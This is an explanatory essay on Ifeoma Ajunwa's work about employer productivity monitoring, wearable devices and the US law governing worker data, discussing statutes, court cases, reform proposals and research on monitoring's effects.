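# Ifeoma Ajunwa on productivity monitoring, wearables and worker data

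## Ajunwa's claim that workplace data needs a new legal research agenda

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a US law professor who studies how employers use software and sensors to hire, watch and judge workers. She taught at Cornell University and then at the University of North Carolina before moving in July 2023 to Emory University, where she directs a program on AI and the law. Her essay *Algorithms at Work* appeared in the Saint Louis University Law Journal in 2018, and Cambridge University Press published her book *The Quantified Worker* in 2023. In the essay, she predicts that productivity monitoring applications and wearable devices will lead to new controversies in employment and labor law that privacy law scholars will need to study.

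A productivity monitoring application is software that records what a worker does so that the employer can measure output. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017) describes how the freelance marketplace Upwork took random snapshots of a freelancer's screen six times an hour, logged keystrokes and mouse clicks, and let the client look in at any time. A wearable is a device worn on the body that records movement, location or bodily signs, such as the badges some hospitals give nurses to track how often they wash their hands. Automated management is the use of software to assign, pace, evaluate or discipline work. Ajunwa calls such systems "mechanical managers" and, in Hendrix (2023), *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*, gives the example of an Amazon worker who learns from a text message that he has missed a productivity quota and lost his job.

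### What the law already allows

Employment at will, the default rule for private jobs in the United States, lets either party end the relationship at any time, for any reason that a statute or contract doesn't forbid. A worker who refuses a tracking app can therefore lose the job. Ajunwa and colleagues give little weight to a worker's consent because the employer can make it a condition of getting or keeping the position. In 2017 they found no federal statute that expressly limited how closely an employer could watch its staff, and only two states, Delaware and Connecticut, that required employers to tell workers about electronic tracking.

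The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 looks like the statute most likely to help. One part, the Wiretap Act, forbids intercepting a message in transit unless one party to the message consents. An employer rarely needs that consent, because it can read the stored copy instead. The other part, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorized access to stored messages, but an employer already has authorization if it runs the mail system or if the employment contract grants it access.

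State law gives workers some protection. The tort of intrusion lets a person sue someone who deliberately intrudes on their private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A worker's claim depends largely on whether they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that someone in their position could fairly expect not to be watched. Protection varies widely by state, and Ajunwa and colleagues quote the judgment that in some cases it "has not protected against even outrageous forms of employer intrusions".

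Several other laws touch workplace data without being about monitoring:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids discrimination against qualified people with disabilities and restricts medical examinations by employers.
- The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), of 2008, forbids genetic discrimination and generally bars employers from collecting genetic information about workers or their relatives.
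- The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), of 1996, governs how health care providers and insurers handle patients' records, and gives the patient no right to sue under it.
- Workers' compensation, a set of mostly state-run insurance schemes, pays for injuries on the job without asking who was at fault, and usually bars a suit against the employer.

Ajunwa and colleagues try reading the discrimination statutes as privacy laws. On this reading, an employer that watched its staff to learn who prayed at break time might violate Title VII, because the information has no use except to discriminate. They think this reading would give workers little protection, because the statutes punish discrimination and federal law does not count the loss of privacy from being watched as a harm in itself.

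### The essay and its argument

*Algorithms at Work* appeared in a 2018 journal issue titled *Law, Technology, and the Organization of Work*, alongside articles on union organizing under surveillance and on discrimination in online recruiting. In the first of its three parts, Ajunwa argues that monitoring applications will prompt a reckoning between the employer's financial interest in measuring productivity and the employee's interest in privacy. She adds that, ironically, the same applications may be "both sword and shield" for hostile work environments, which in law are those where harassment is severe or pervasive enough to change the conditions of the job. A program that archives every message can preserve proof of harassment, but it can also give a supervisor who reads those messages a new way to harass.

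Part II covers wearables and the legal issues they raise: privacy, unlawful discrimination, worker safety and workers' compensation. In Part III, the research agenda, Ajunwa asks scholars to define "a reasonable expectation of privacy" for employees and to decide what data employers may collect and how they may use it.

Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Monitoring applications and wearables have changed how firms manage workers.
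2. Legislators and judges made the existing rules with older forms of supervision in mind.
3. Where the new practices meet the old rules, disputes will arise that the rules do not clearly settle.
4. So legal scholars should prepare for those disputes.

The first premise is partly a claim about how common monitoring is, which depends on which tools one counts. Ajunwa and colleagues cite an American Management Association survey in which at least 66 percent of US companies monitored internet use, 45 percent logged keystrokes and 43 percent tracked email. *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants wider adoption, finds that few American firms have taken up the newer workplace technologies, and that those which have are mostly large manufacturers. It also warns that policymakers who treat the tools only as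 surveillance will deprive workers of gains in health and safety. Both findings can be true, because logging activity on company computers is common and the newer devices are not yet. The claim in *The Quantified Worker* that most workers already live under constant tracking is therefore better supported for software than for wearables. Low adoption does little to weaken the essay's argument, though, because a scholar who wants to prepare for disputes would rather start before the devices are widespread.

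The essay largely assumes the second premise rather than trying to prove it. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* makes the fuller case, with the Stored Communications Act as its main example. Congress wrote the Act before the web existed and framed it around access to a "facility" that holds messages.

James Comer, the senior Republican on a House subcommittee, and Esther Lander, an employment lawyer, disputed this premise at a February 2020 hearing where Ajunwa testified (House Committee on Education and Labor, *The Future of Work*, 2021). Comer said that existing protections "are broadly written and continue to apply to new and emerging technologies". Lander conceded that the federal guidelines on employee selection date from 1978, but said they require an employer to justify a screening tool that disadvantages a protected group by tying it to the job. She argued that a tool that had learned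 to prefer applicants from one zip code would fail this requirement, even if people from that zip code did perform better.

This is a good answer about hiring, but it doesn't address the essay's subject. The protections Comer lists forbid discrimination on certain grounds, and a firm can log every employee's keystrokes without discriminating against anyone. Ajunwa is closer to her opponents on Title VII than the hearing suggests. In a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home*, she said that the statute needs reinterpreting and that nobody has to start over, although her reinterpretation would give workers a new ground to sue.

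### How new is the monitoring?

Ajunwa told Congress, in *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020), that technology now quantifies workers "in a manner and to a degree, previously unseen in history". She uses the term "quantified worker" for someone whose employer measures fit, productivity and wellness in minute detail. *The Quantified Worker* opens with a composite portrait of one. Her wristband reports her sleep to a wellness program, software logs her keystrokes and photographs her screen, and another program monitors her behavior on LinkedIn for signs that she plans to leave.

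The claim is in tension with Ajunwa's own account of how old workplace monitoring is. Allan Pinkerton formed his detective agency in 1855 after consulting with businesses that included six Midwestern railroads, and its agents infiltrated unions and enforced company rules. Congress responded in 1893 with an act that restricted hiring of such agencies by the federal government but not by private employers. Early in the twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted scientific management, in which managers watched a job closely, broke it into small tasks, and standardized the quickest way to do each one. Ajunwa said in Reimagining the Internet that Taylor focused on the task and that Henry Ford shifted the focus to the worker. Detectives from Ford's Sociological Department went into workers' homes to find out what they ate and whether they drank, and followed them on their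 days off to see whether they gambled. The book goes back further, to the pricing of Roman slaves and the counting of the cotton that enslaved Africans picked in the Americas.

The clearest change is in the cost of monitoring. Taylor had to follow each worker around with a clipboard, and Ford's detectives could not be in every house. In 2009, UPS fitted its trucks with about two hundred sensors each, which tracked everything from speed to the length of stops. Within four years, Ajunwa and colleagues report, the company was handling 1.4 million more packages a day with a thousand fewer drivers. The figures do not separate the effect of the sensors from that of other changes at UPS, but they show why a firm would want them. Cheaper monitoring is a difference of degree, but it matters to lawyers because as long as monitoring was expensive, the expense protected workers and Congress could leave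 the subject alone. When monitoring is cheap, the lack of a rule leaves employers free to do it.

Monitoring workers outside the workplace has a weaker claim to being new, since Ford's detectives already did it. A phone, however, can track a worker around the clock, which his detectives could not do. In the 2015 California case *Arias v. Intermex Wire Transfer*, a woman lost her job after she deleted an employer's app that recorded her movements at all hours, even when she was off work and had switched the app off.

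Ajunwa's history covers the permanence of worker data less than other scholars' work does. Bales and Stone (2020), in *The Invisible Web at Work*, describe electronic records that form a lasting résumé and follow a worker from job to job. Ajunwa makes the related point that portable data could leave applicants "algorithmically blackballed". Employers kept personnel files and circulated blacklists long before computers, so this too looks like an old practice on a larger scale.

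Inference is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind. GINA covers genetic information and the ADA restricts medical examinations, so each depends on what the employer collects or how. Ajunwa and colleagues argue that employers have moved from health records toward proxies that the law barely regulates, such as search queries, social media activity and the output of predictive analytics. If software can guess at an illness from such data, the employer learns roughly what a medical examination would have revealed without conducting one. Acting on the guess may still be illegal, but the worker may never find out. *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, makes the related claim that systems that rate workers by continually comparing their data often create harms in pay, evaluation and dismissal that existing laws of work do not address.

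"Previously unseen in history" therefore seems right about the degree of monitoring but only partly right about its manner. The essay's case for a new research agenda does not depend on the monitoring being unprecedented. In the 1980s the federal Office of Technology Assessment reported in *The Electronic Supervisor* that computer monitoring raised questions of fairness and privacy, and that no law required the monitoring to be fair. If that gap already existed some thirty years before *Algorithms at Work*, the research agenda is overdue, even if every new tool only does more cheaply what Taylor did with a clipboard.

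### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers of *The Quantified Worker* have mostly accepted its diagnosis. Kwan (2024), a law librarian at the University of Toronto, agreed in *Book Review* that the dystopia of the opening pages is "already here". Kwan compared the book with Brishen Rogers's *Data and Democracy at Work*, also from 2023, and found Rogers more theoretical and more concerned with the domination of the working class, and Ajunwa stronger on race and disability. The law scholar Antonio Aloisi praised the book's attention to the structural limits of current legislation, in a line quoted by its publisher. Publishers choose favorable quotes, so this is weak evidence of Aloisi's overall opinion.

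In *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, a review in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, Kumar (2024) calls the proposed reforms necessary but doubts that governments or companies have the political will to carry them out. Kumar also questions Ajunwa's account of who gains from surveillance. Ajunwa writes that management no longer needs to be present to exert control, because the pace of the fastest worker coerces the rest. Kumar responds by citing Graham Sewell and James Barker, who argue that surveillance can also give workers some power to hold colleagues and superiors to account.

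Kumar also remarks, as praise, that Ajunwa does not object to large-scale data collection unless it encroaches on the rights of workers and minorities. Her book partly supports this. In it, she imagines unions using real-time worker data in bargaining, and employers paying workers for data that helps to automate their jobs, an idea she develops as "captured capital". But the scope of the exception depends on which rights count. If only freedom from discrimination counts, an employer could collect a great deal of data without violating it. In 2017, however, Ajunwa and colleagues called workers' privacy a civil rights issue in itself, partly for the sake of human dignity. If privacy counts too, tracking someone off duty encroaches on their rights even if the firm uses the data harmlessly. This second reading fits her testimony better. It also makes her position depend on how much privacy a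 worker can claim, a question that Part III of the essay leaves to other scholars.

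## Productivity monitoring and the employee's expectation of privacy

A contract can fix a worker's hours, but the worker keeps some discretion over effort, and the employer often can't see how the worker uses it. Economists treat this as an agency problem, in which one party pays another to act for it but knows less about what gets done. Monitoring gives the employer more of that information. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, describe agency theory as the most prominent reason to expect monitoring to raise output.

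Ajunwa told the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard that employers have a stake in ensuring productivity and deterring misconduct, but that surveillance becomes a problem when it is intrusive or pervasive.

Monitoring software collects far more than a count of finished work. *Worker Privacy*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, describes programs that send the employer screenshots and location data, and some that let the employer switch on a webcam or microphone without the worker's knowledge. Other products let colleagues monitor each other. BetterWorks, which Ajunwa and colleagues discuss, shows the whole company each employee's progress as a tree that grows with accomplishments and shrivels with poor productivity. The employer gets any benefit from an extra measurement while the worker loses privacy, so the employer has little financial reason to stop unless a law or a union makes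 that loss expensive for the company.

### How courts decide what a worker may expect

The reasonable expectation of privacy test comes from cases about police searches. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts applying it ask whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society considers that expectation reasonable. The amendment does not bind private employers, but judges ask a similar question when a worker sues one for intrusion.

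The leading workplace case is *O'Connor v. Ortega*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1987. Magno Ortega, a doctor at a California state hospital, was on leave while the hospital investigated him for mismanagement and sexual harassment. Officials searched the desk and filing cabinets in his office and took personal items that they later used to discredit one of his witnesses. Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Rehnquist Court* reproduces the opinions.

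Four justices held that a public employer needs only reasonable grounds to start a work-related search, not a warrant or probable cause, and that the search must go no further than those grounds justify. They would decide case by case whether an employee had any expectation of privacy in an office, in light of the "operational realities" of the workplace. Justice Scalia, who agreed only with the result, thought that the Constitution covers government offices as a general matter, but that searches a private employer would regard as normal are reasonable.

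The plurality had remarked that employees could protect their belongings by leaving them at home. Justice Blackmun, dissenting with three others, answered that "the workplace has become another home for most working Americans". People who spend most of their day at work make personal calls and deal with private business there, so their work and private lives can't be neatly separated. He was writing about drawers and telephones, but his point applies more strongly to a laptop or a phone, which holds private messages whether or not its user decided to bring them to work.

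Scalia agreed with the dissenters that Ortega had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his office, so a majority of the justices took that view. Ajunwa and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they call it well established that government employees have no reasonable expectation of privacy at work. Ortega eventually won a verdict, which an appeals court upheld in 1998.

Workers face a difficulty because the "operational realities" include the employer's own policies. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) notes that expectations vary with what a workplace announces and what it does in practice. If a firm tells its staff that it logs every keystroke, they can no longer fairly expect unlogged typing, so the announcement defeats any claim over the logging. The employer can therefore set the standard for a test that is supposed to limit it. In *Bourke v. Nissan* (1993), a California appeals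 court held that employees who had signed a form restricting company computers to business use had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their email.

Dery (2020), in *Trading Privacy for Promotion?*, warns that wide acceptance of sensors by employees could undermine any later claim that they expected privacy. A worker who accepts a sensor to avoid unemployment would then weaken other workers' claims as well.

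In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania ruled that a manager, Michael Smyth, had no reasonable expectation of privacy in emails he had sent to his supervisor, even though his employer had promised that email was confidential. Pillsbury had repeatedly given its staff that assurance and had said it would not use messages as grounds for dismissal, but it dismissed Smyth over the emails. This is an old decision by a single trial judge, but it suggests that the circularity of the reasonable-expectation test favors employers.

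The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). A California police department had read a sergeant's text messages from a pager it had issued to him. The city's written policy allowed monitoring, but a supervisor had told officers that he wouldn't read their messages if they paid for any excess use. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the sergeant had an expectation of privacy, but upheld the search as reasonable.

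Ajunwa asks scholars to define a reasonable expectation of privacy for employees, by which she means a standard that an employer can't change just by issuing a memo. Blackmun's dissent offers a start. He considered the kind of search as well as the openness of the office, so an employee might have no expectation of privacy against a colleague who drops by but still have one against investigators who come after hours looking for evidence. For software, this would mean asking what the employer is looking for and how far the search goes, and treating a notice as one fact among several.

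### *Arias v. Intermex*

Myrna Arias, a sales executive in Bakersfield, California, sued her former employer, the money-transfer company Intermex, in May 2015. According to her complaint, as reported by Courthouse News, her boss told her and several colleagues in April 2014 to download Xora, an app that tracked their phones by GPS. When she asked whether Intermex would follow them off the clock, he admitted that it would and bragged that he had known how fast she was driving at specific moments. Arias told him that she had no problem with tracking during working hours, but compared tracking outside those hours to a prisoner's ankle bracelet. He also required her to keep the phone on at all hours for clients. She uninstalled the app, he scolded her, and Intermex dismissed her a few weeks later.

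No court found these allegations to be true. The parties settled out of court, according to Shaw's May 2017 post *GPS Tracking of Employee Devices*. Ajunwa and colleagues present the tracking and the dismissal as fact in their introduction and attribute them to the plaintiff only in a later passage.

A precedent is a court's answer to a legal question, which later courts must follow or at least weigh. The Intermex settlement set no precedent because it was a contract that ended the lawsuit before the court had to decide whether off-duty tracking is legal. Neither future plaintiffs nor future employers can cite it as a ruling on that question. Intermex may have settled because it expected to lose, or because a trial would have cost more than the payment.

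Shaw looks for clues to how a court would have ruled in two cases about cars. In *Elgin v. Coca-Cola*, a company investigating missing cash hid a GPS tracker on a company vehicle that an employee drove on and off duty. The employee lost, partly because the company owned the vehicle and partly because a vehicle's movements on the road are public. In *Cunningham v. New York State Department of Labor*, the state put a tracker on an employee's own car because it suspected him of falsifying his time sheets. The court accepted that the employer could track the car during working hours, but found the search unreasonable because the tracking continued through evenings, weekends and a vacation.

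Arias would have had little to complain about, as she said herself, if Intermex had tracked her only during working hours. It is harder to say how ownership of the phone affects her claim. ABA Journal's *Sales exec claims she was fired for removing app* reports that the company had issued it, which under *Elgin* would help Intermex. But unlike a delivery van, a phone goes with its user into bedrooms and doctors' offices. *Cunningham* would help Arias, but the employer in that case was the state, so constitutional limits on searches applied to it directly. The two cases differ in both who owned the vehicle and who the employer was, so they can't show which fact matters more.

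Someone who agrees to tracking usually can't sue for intrusion, but it is also uncertain what counts as consent and what it covers. Arias objected, but if she had tapped "accept" and kept quiet, a court might well have treated that as consent, while Ajunwa and colleagues would call it ceremonial. Her lawyer told Courthouse News that the app kept running in the background after a user shut it down. If so, she could not have held the company to an agreement to track her only at work. And if she had to answer clients' calls at midnight, it isn't obvious when she was off duty.

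The strength of an employee's privacy claim also depends on the state. Arias could invoke the privacy clause of the California constitution, which, unusually, binds private employers. A claim looks less promising in Massachusetts, where a federal court held in *Rodrigues v. EG Systems* (2009) that a man who lost his job after a nicotine test had no protected privacy interest in being a smoker, because he had never hidden it.

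### Sword and shield

Monitoring affects other interests of workers besides privacy. Ajunwa points out that the same software can help prevent harassment or create it. OnLabor's *Controversies Surrounding Workplace Surveillance* adds that reasonable monitoring can protect employees from false accusations of theft or harassment. An employer is generally liable for harassment between coworkers if it knew or should have known about it and failed to act, so a firm that scans every message will find it hard to claim it did not know.

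Some vendors sell software that automatically looks for harassment. In *#MeTooBots and the AI Workplace*, Eisenstadt argues that such tools may lack the nuance the task requires and may expose women and people of color to unwarranted investigations. This would make the workplace more hostile for people who were already marginal in it. Ajunwa also worries about how people use surveillance, and told the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard that it can serve to single out certain employees for harassment.

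Rules about who can open the archive would do more here than a rule about how much to record, although a smaller archive also gives a harasser less material to use. If only an independent investigator can open it, and only after a complaint, most of the protection remains and a harassing supervisor gains little. If line managers can browse it at will, the victim may never learn what it contains.

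### Three possible statutes

Ajunwa and colleagues consider three possible federal statutes. The broadest, an omnibus privacy law on the European model, would cover everyone's data, at work or elsewhere. They reject it as a solution for workers because a law that broad tends to rely on notice and consent, and they give a worker's consent little weight. Limiting collection to work-related purposes would not help much either, because the employer can call almost anything work-related. The narrowest, the Employee Health Information Privacy Act (EHIPA), would protect health data collected by wellness programs and work-related devices.

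The Employee Privacy Protection Act (EPPA) falls between them. It would limit monitoring to actual workplaces and work tasks. It would prohibit surveillance of workers' location or activities outside the workplace and forbid productivity apps from monitoring anyone off duty. An employer could not avoid these limits by giving notice or getting a signature, even if it made monitoring a condition of the job. If Arias's allegations were true, Intermex would have violated such a law regardless of who owned the phone or what she had signed.

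The obvious objection to the EPPA is that it would restrict freedom of contract, since some workers might gladly accept round-the-clock tracking for higher pay. Arias's boss allegedly made a crude version of this argument when he told her to put up with the app because Intermex paid more than her other employer. Ajunwa and colleagues reply that undue influence negates the intent a contract requires, and that workers could still choose tracking products for themselves.

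The reply is weak as a point of contract doctrine. Courts ordinarily find undue influence where someone exploits a relationship of trust or applies excessive pressure, and an unattractive job offer does neither. The paper's comparison with the minimum wage is better. A worker can't agree to work for less than the minimum, however freely, because one person's agreement would put pressure on everyone else to accept the same terms. Congress has applied a similar rule to one form of surveillance. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which shares the EPPA's initials, bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, and a worker can't waive that protection except when settling a case.

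A harder problem is defining the limits of monitoring. Ajunwa and colleagues fault the omnibus law because employers could stretch the phrase "work-related", but they could also stretch the EPPA's "work tasks". Limits based on place and time are firmer than those based on purpose, but they weaken when employees work from home or are always on call. Blackmun saw the workplace becoming another home, and the EPPA would also need a rule for remote workers, who work where they live.

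The EPPA would also place almost no limits on intense monitoring during working hours. An employer could still photograph a screen every ten minutes or count keystrokes all day. The article opens with an example from January 2016, when the British newspaper the *Daily Telegraph* put boxes under its journalists' desks to detect heat and motion, then removed them after an outcry. The EPPA probably would not have prohibited those boxes, since they recorded whether people were at their desks in an actual workplace. Matt Bodie, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2017, observed that it spends little time on why surveillance is bad and assumes that sustained observation is noxious. That assumption is probably safe for off-duty tracking, but a limit on monitoring during the working day would need evidence about how such monitoring affects workers and output.

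### Whether monitoring raises output

Ajunwa said in Reimagining the Internet that greater surveillance can make workers less creative and sometimes less productive. The ACLU of Missouri quotes her on the "opposition feeling" that monitoring can create.

Siegel and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, statistically pooling 70 independent samples from earlier studies. The samples came from experiments that switched monitoring on or off, comparisons of monitored and unmonitored groups, and surveys. The results are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

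| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

On average, monitoring had no detectable relationship with performance. This weakens the standard justification for monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring lowers output. The other effects are real but small. For stress, a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about one percent of the variation.

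However, Ajunwa said "sometimes", and an average effect near zero doesn't rule that out. The meta-analysis estimates that true effects on performance have a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If they follow a bell curve, most lie between roughly -0.2 and 0.2, so monitoring probably reduces performance in some settings and raises it in others. The same system could also make one worker resentful and push another to work faster, leaving an average near zero.

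The effects of monitoring seem to depend on its design. Monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 in studies where the system gave workers feedback, and -0.02 in studies where it did not. Performance targets were associated with lower job satisfaction, but they may also improve performance. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not increase performance, and that workers had better attitudes toward monitoring that was transparent and less invasive.

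These numbers have several limitations. Half of the studies in the Siegel meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, before most of the software that worries Ajunwa. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Laboratory studies found no link with stress, while field studies found one of 0.16, so laboratory studies probably understate the effect on people who need the job. Field studies also found a slightly positive link with performance, 0.04, though the interval included zero. Many of the field studies took place in call centers, where managers have long measured work closely.

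An employer that measures only output would also count a change as a success when it harms workers. Ajunwa and colleagues report that after UPS fitted sensors to its trucks, drivers made more deliveries but described a "mental whip" and broke safety rules to keep up.

The evidence supports blanket monitoring less than employers usually claim. It also supports Ajunwa's argument about productivity less than her argument about privacy. Her opposition to off-duty tracking doesn't depend on the productivity argument, because she and her coauthors reject such tracking as a violation of rights regardless of its effect on output.

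### The law in late 2026

Congress has not enacted the EPPA or anything like it. *Employee Privacy Rights* still describes employee privacy as governed by a combination of federal statutes and state law. The closest federal bill, the Stop Spying Bosses Act of 2023, would have required employers to disclose their monitoring and restricted the collection of off-duty data. It lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

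Two federal agencies tried to apply existing statutes more broadly to worker monitoring and data, then withdrew their guidance. Equitable Growth (2024), a research group, warned that employers can use automated monitoring to discipline workers who try to organize. In an October 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organize, urged the board to presume that monitoring is unlawful when it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from exercising that right. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the labor statute still forbids employers to spy on union activity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2024 that credit reporting law covers some worker dossiers and scores that outside firms compile, and it withdrew that advice in May 2025.

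New York has joined Connecticut and Delaware in requiring employers to notify employees of electronic monitoring. Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email, internet use or phone calls have had to tell new employees in writing and get a signed acknowledgment. The state's attorney general can seek fines that start at $500. These notice requirements don't limit the monitoring itself. They may even help the employer in court, because the acknowledgment is good evidence that the employee expected no privacy.

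California goes further. Its consumer privacy statute has fully covered employees of larger businesses since January 2023, so workers can ask to see, correct and in some cases delete the data their employer holds. Regulations under the statute took effect in January 2026, but employers have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated tools used for significant decisions about workers. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. He objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even simple tools. Bortnick argues in the *UC Law Journal* that California needs comprehensive legislation on workplace monitoring to give workers the privacy its constitution guarantees.

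## Wearables, health data and injury claims

Unlike monitoring software, a wearable takes readings from the worker's body, often continuously, and these can reveal health conditions that the employer may not ask about. A keystroke log might show that someone slowed down in the afternoon, while a wristband might show that their resting heart rate has climbed for several weeks, as it does in pregnancy.

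GAO, Congress's audit agency, sorts industrial wearables by whether they support the body (as exoskeletons do), warn of changes in vital signs or surroundings, train workers to move better, or track location.

Ajunwa's essay identifies three legal problems with wearables: privacy, discrimination, and safety together with workers' compensation. A hypothetical warehouse worker, Dana, can illustrate them. Her employer has issued her a waist sensor that buzzes when she bends badly while moving packages, and a wristband from its wellness program that records her heart rate and sleep. One afternoon she hurts her back. Devices like the waist sensor are already on sale. Synapsis' *Between Work and Tear* (2025) discusses one called Kinetic and argues that such devices have as much to do with insurance and workers' compensation as with efficiency. Kinetic works with insurers to supply its devices at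 no charge, so the insurer that would pay Dana's claim may have helped supply her sensor.

### Who holds the data

Ajunwa and colleagues point out that a device an employer gives a worker remains the employer's property, so the employer can read its data at any time without the worker's permission. The data are often stored on the vendor's servers, and what the vendor and the employer can each see then depends on a contract between them to which the worker is not a party.

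HIPAA may protect less of Dana's data than she expects, because it binds only health plans, most health care providers, and the contractors that handle records for them. Her doctor has to comply with it, but the company that makes the waist sensor does not, and neither does the warehouse when it acts as her employer. HIPAA covers the wristband's data if the wellness program is part of the company's group health plan, but not if the employer runs the program separately, and Dana can't tell from the device which is the case.

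Ajunwa and colleagues suggest that employees could use HIPAA indirectly, by citing it as the standard of care in a negligence suit. In *Acosta v. Byrum*, a North Carolina appeals court allowed a patient to do this in her suit against a psychiatrist, who had allegedly let an office manager use his access code to open her records. But HIPAA already applied to the psychiatrist, and an employer it doesn't cover could reply that it never owed Dana that standard of care.

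### Disability, pregnancy and age

Ajunwa's *Wearable Tech* (2023) is a chapter in the "Quantified Discrimination" part of *The Quantified Worker*. The ADA, the most important statute here, forbids employers from requiring medical examinations or asking questions likely to reveal a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This protects all employees, whether or not they have a disability.

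In December 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, published a fact sheet applying these rules to wearables. Argento, Kelley and O'Brien report in *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring* that the agency thought using a device to collect medical information could count as a medical examination. An employer that made everyone wear one without a business need could be liable. The agency also advised employers to keep medical readings out of personnel files.

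The EEOC removed the fact sheet from its website in early 2025, but this did not change the ADA, because the fact sheet only explained the agency's reading of the law. Much of its reasoning still appears in *Wearable Technology in the Workplace* (April 2026), an outline by the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, which enforces employment law for Congress's own staff. The outline does not bind private employers, and it reports "little to no relevant case law" on wearables at work. The EEOC's view that using a wearable can amount to a medical examination is therefore plausible but largely untested in court.

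One factor in deciding whether a test is medical, under EEOC guidance from 2000, is whether it measures how someone performs a task or how their body responds to it. Dana's waist sensor counts bends, which is closer to measuring performance, while the wristband tracks heart rate, which is a bodily response. The warehouse would therefore take a bigger legal risk by requiring the wristband than the waist sensor. It could still offer the wristband through a voluntary health program, which the ADA allows.

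Even a device with no medical function can expose a disability. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights gives the example of an employee with a gastrointestinal condition whose location tracker shows long restroom breaks. An employer that disciplines the employee for those breaks could violate the ADA. If the employer tracks people secretly, the employee may never have disclosed the condition, and the employer may punish them for a disability it doesn't know about.

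According to the outline, a wearable's readings can also be affected by hormonal changes and lost sleep during pregnancy, and by health changes that come with age. The federal statutes on pregnancy and age discrimination have no equivalent of the ADA's general limit on medical examinations. They mostly matter once the employer acts on what it has learned, and by then Dana may have no way to find out why she lost a promotion. Errors in the data can also lead to discrimination. Many wristbands measure the pulse with green light, which may be less accurate on darker skin, so a firm that relied on the readings could violate Title VII.

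GINA covers genetic tests and family medical history, so it applies less easily to wearables that record a worker's pulse or bending. It matters more for the wellness programs that hand out the devices. Ajunwa told members of the House Committee on Education and Labor in 2020 that genetic testing in these programs contradicts "both the letter and the spirit" of GINA and the ADA. She overstates the conflict with GINA's letter, because the statute lets an employer offer genetic services through a wellness program if the employee gives prior, knowing, voluntary and written authorization.

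The main dispute is over when a wellness program counts as voluntary. Flambeau, a manufacturer, paid about three quarters of the health premium for employees who completed its wellness program's medical tests. The EEOC sued, alleging that Flambeau had canceled the insurance of a man who did not complete them and left him to pay the full cost. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets employers offer rewards worth up to 30 percent of the cost of coverage for meeting health targets. In 2017 a federal court found that the EEOC had not justified its rule that a program could offer incentives of that size and still be voluntary. The rule lapsed in 2019, and the agency withdrew a proposed replacement in 2021.

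### Dana's injury claim

To collect workers' compensation, Dana must show that her injury arose from her work. The waist sensor could help her if, for example, it recorded two hundred deep bends that day and an abrupt change in her movement at 2:40, when she says she felt the pain. Without the sensor, she might have had only her word. But the same log could also defeat her claim. If her movements at 2:40 look ordinary, or if she moved briskly the next morning, the insurer can argue that she hurt herself elsewhere or is exaggerating.

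The wristband gives the insurer more evidence it could use to contest Dana's claim. Workers' Compensation Watch, a Nebraska lawyer's blog, reports that Ajunwa's article *The "black box" at work* mentions an employer that used data about an employee's sleep to deny a compensation claim. The post gives no details of the case and doesn't show how common such denials are. Because workers' compensation ignores fault, the insurer couldn't defeat Dana's claim merely by showing that she came to work tired. It would have to tie the sleep data to the cause of the injury, perhaps by arguing that restless nights in the previous month point to an older back problem. Some states also cut or deny benefits when a worker deliberately ignores safety rules, and a record of fifty ignored buzzes could support that defense.

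Sleep data can look convincing and still mislead. The article *Sleep-inducing algorithms* describes a comparison of five popular trackers in which all but one measured total sleep about as accurately as research-grade motion sensors, though they measured sleep stages less accurately. One wearable, WHOOP, agreed with laboratory recordings 86 to 90 percent of the time on whether the wearer was asleep or awake. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because people are asleep for most of the night. If someone sleeps for 90 percent of the time in bed, a device that reported sleep every minute would also score 90 percent, but it would miss all the wakefulness that an insurer would want to prove.

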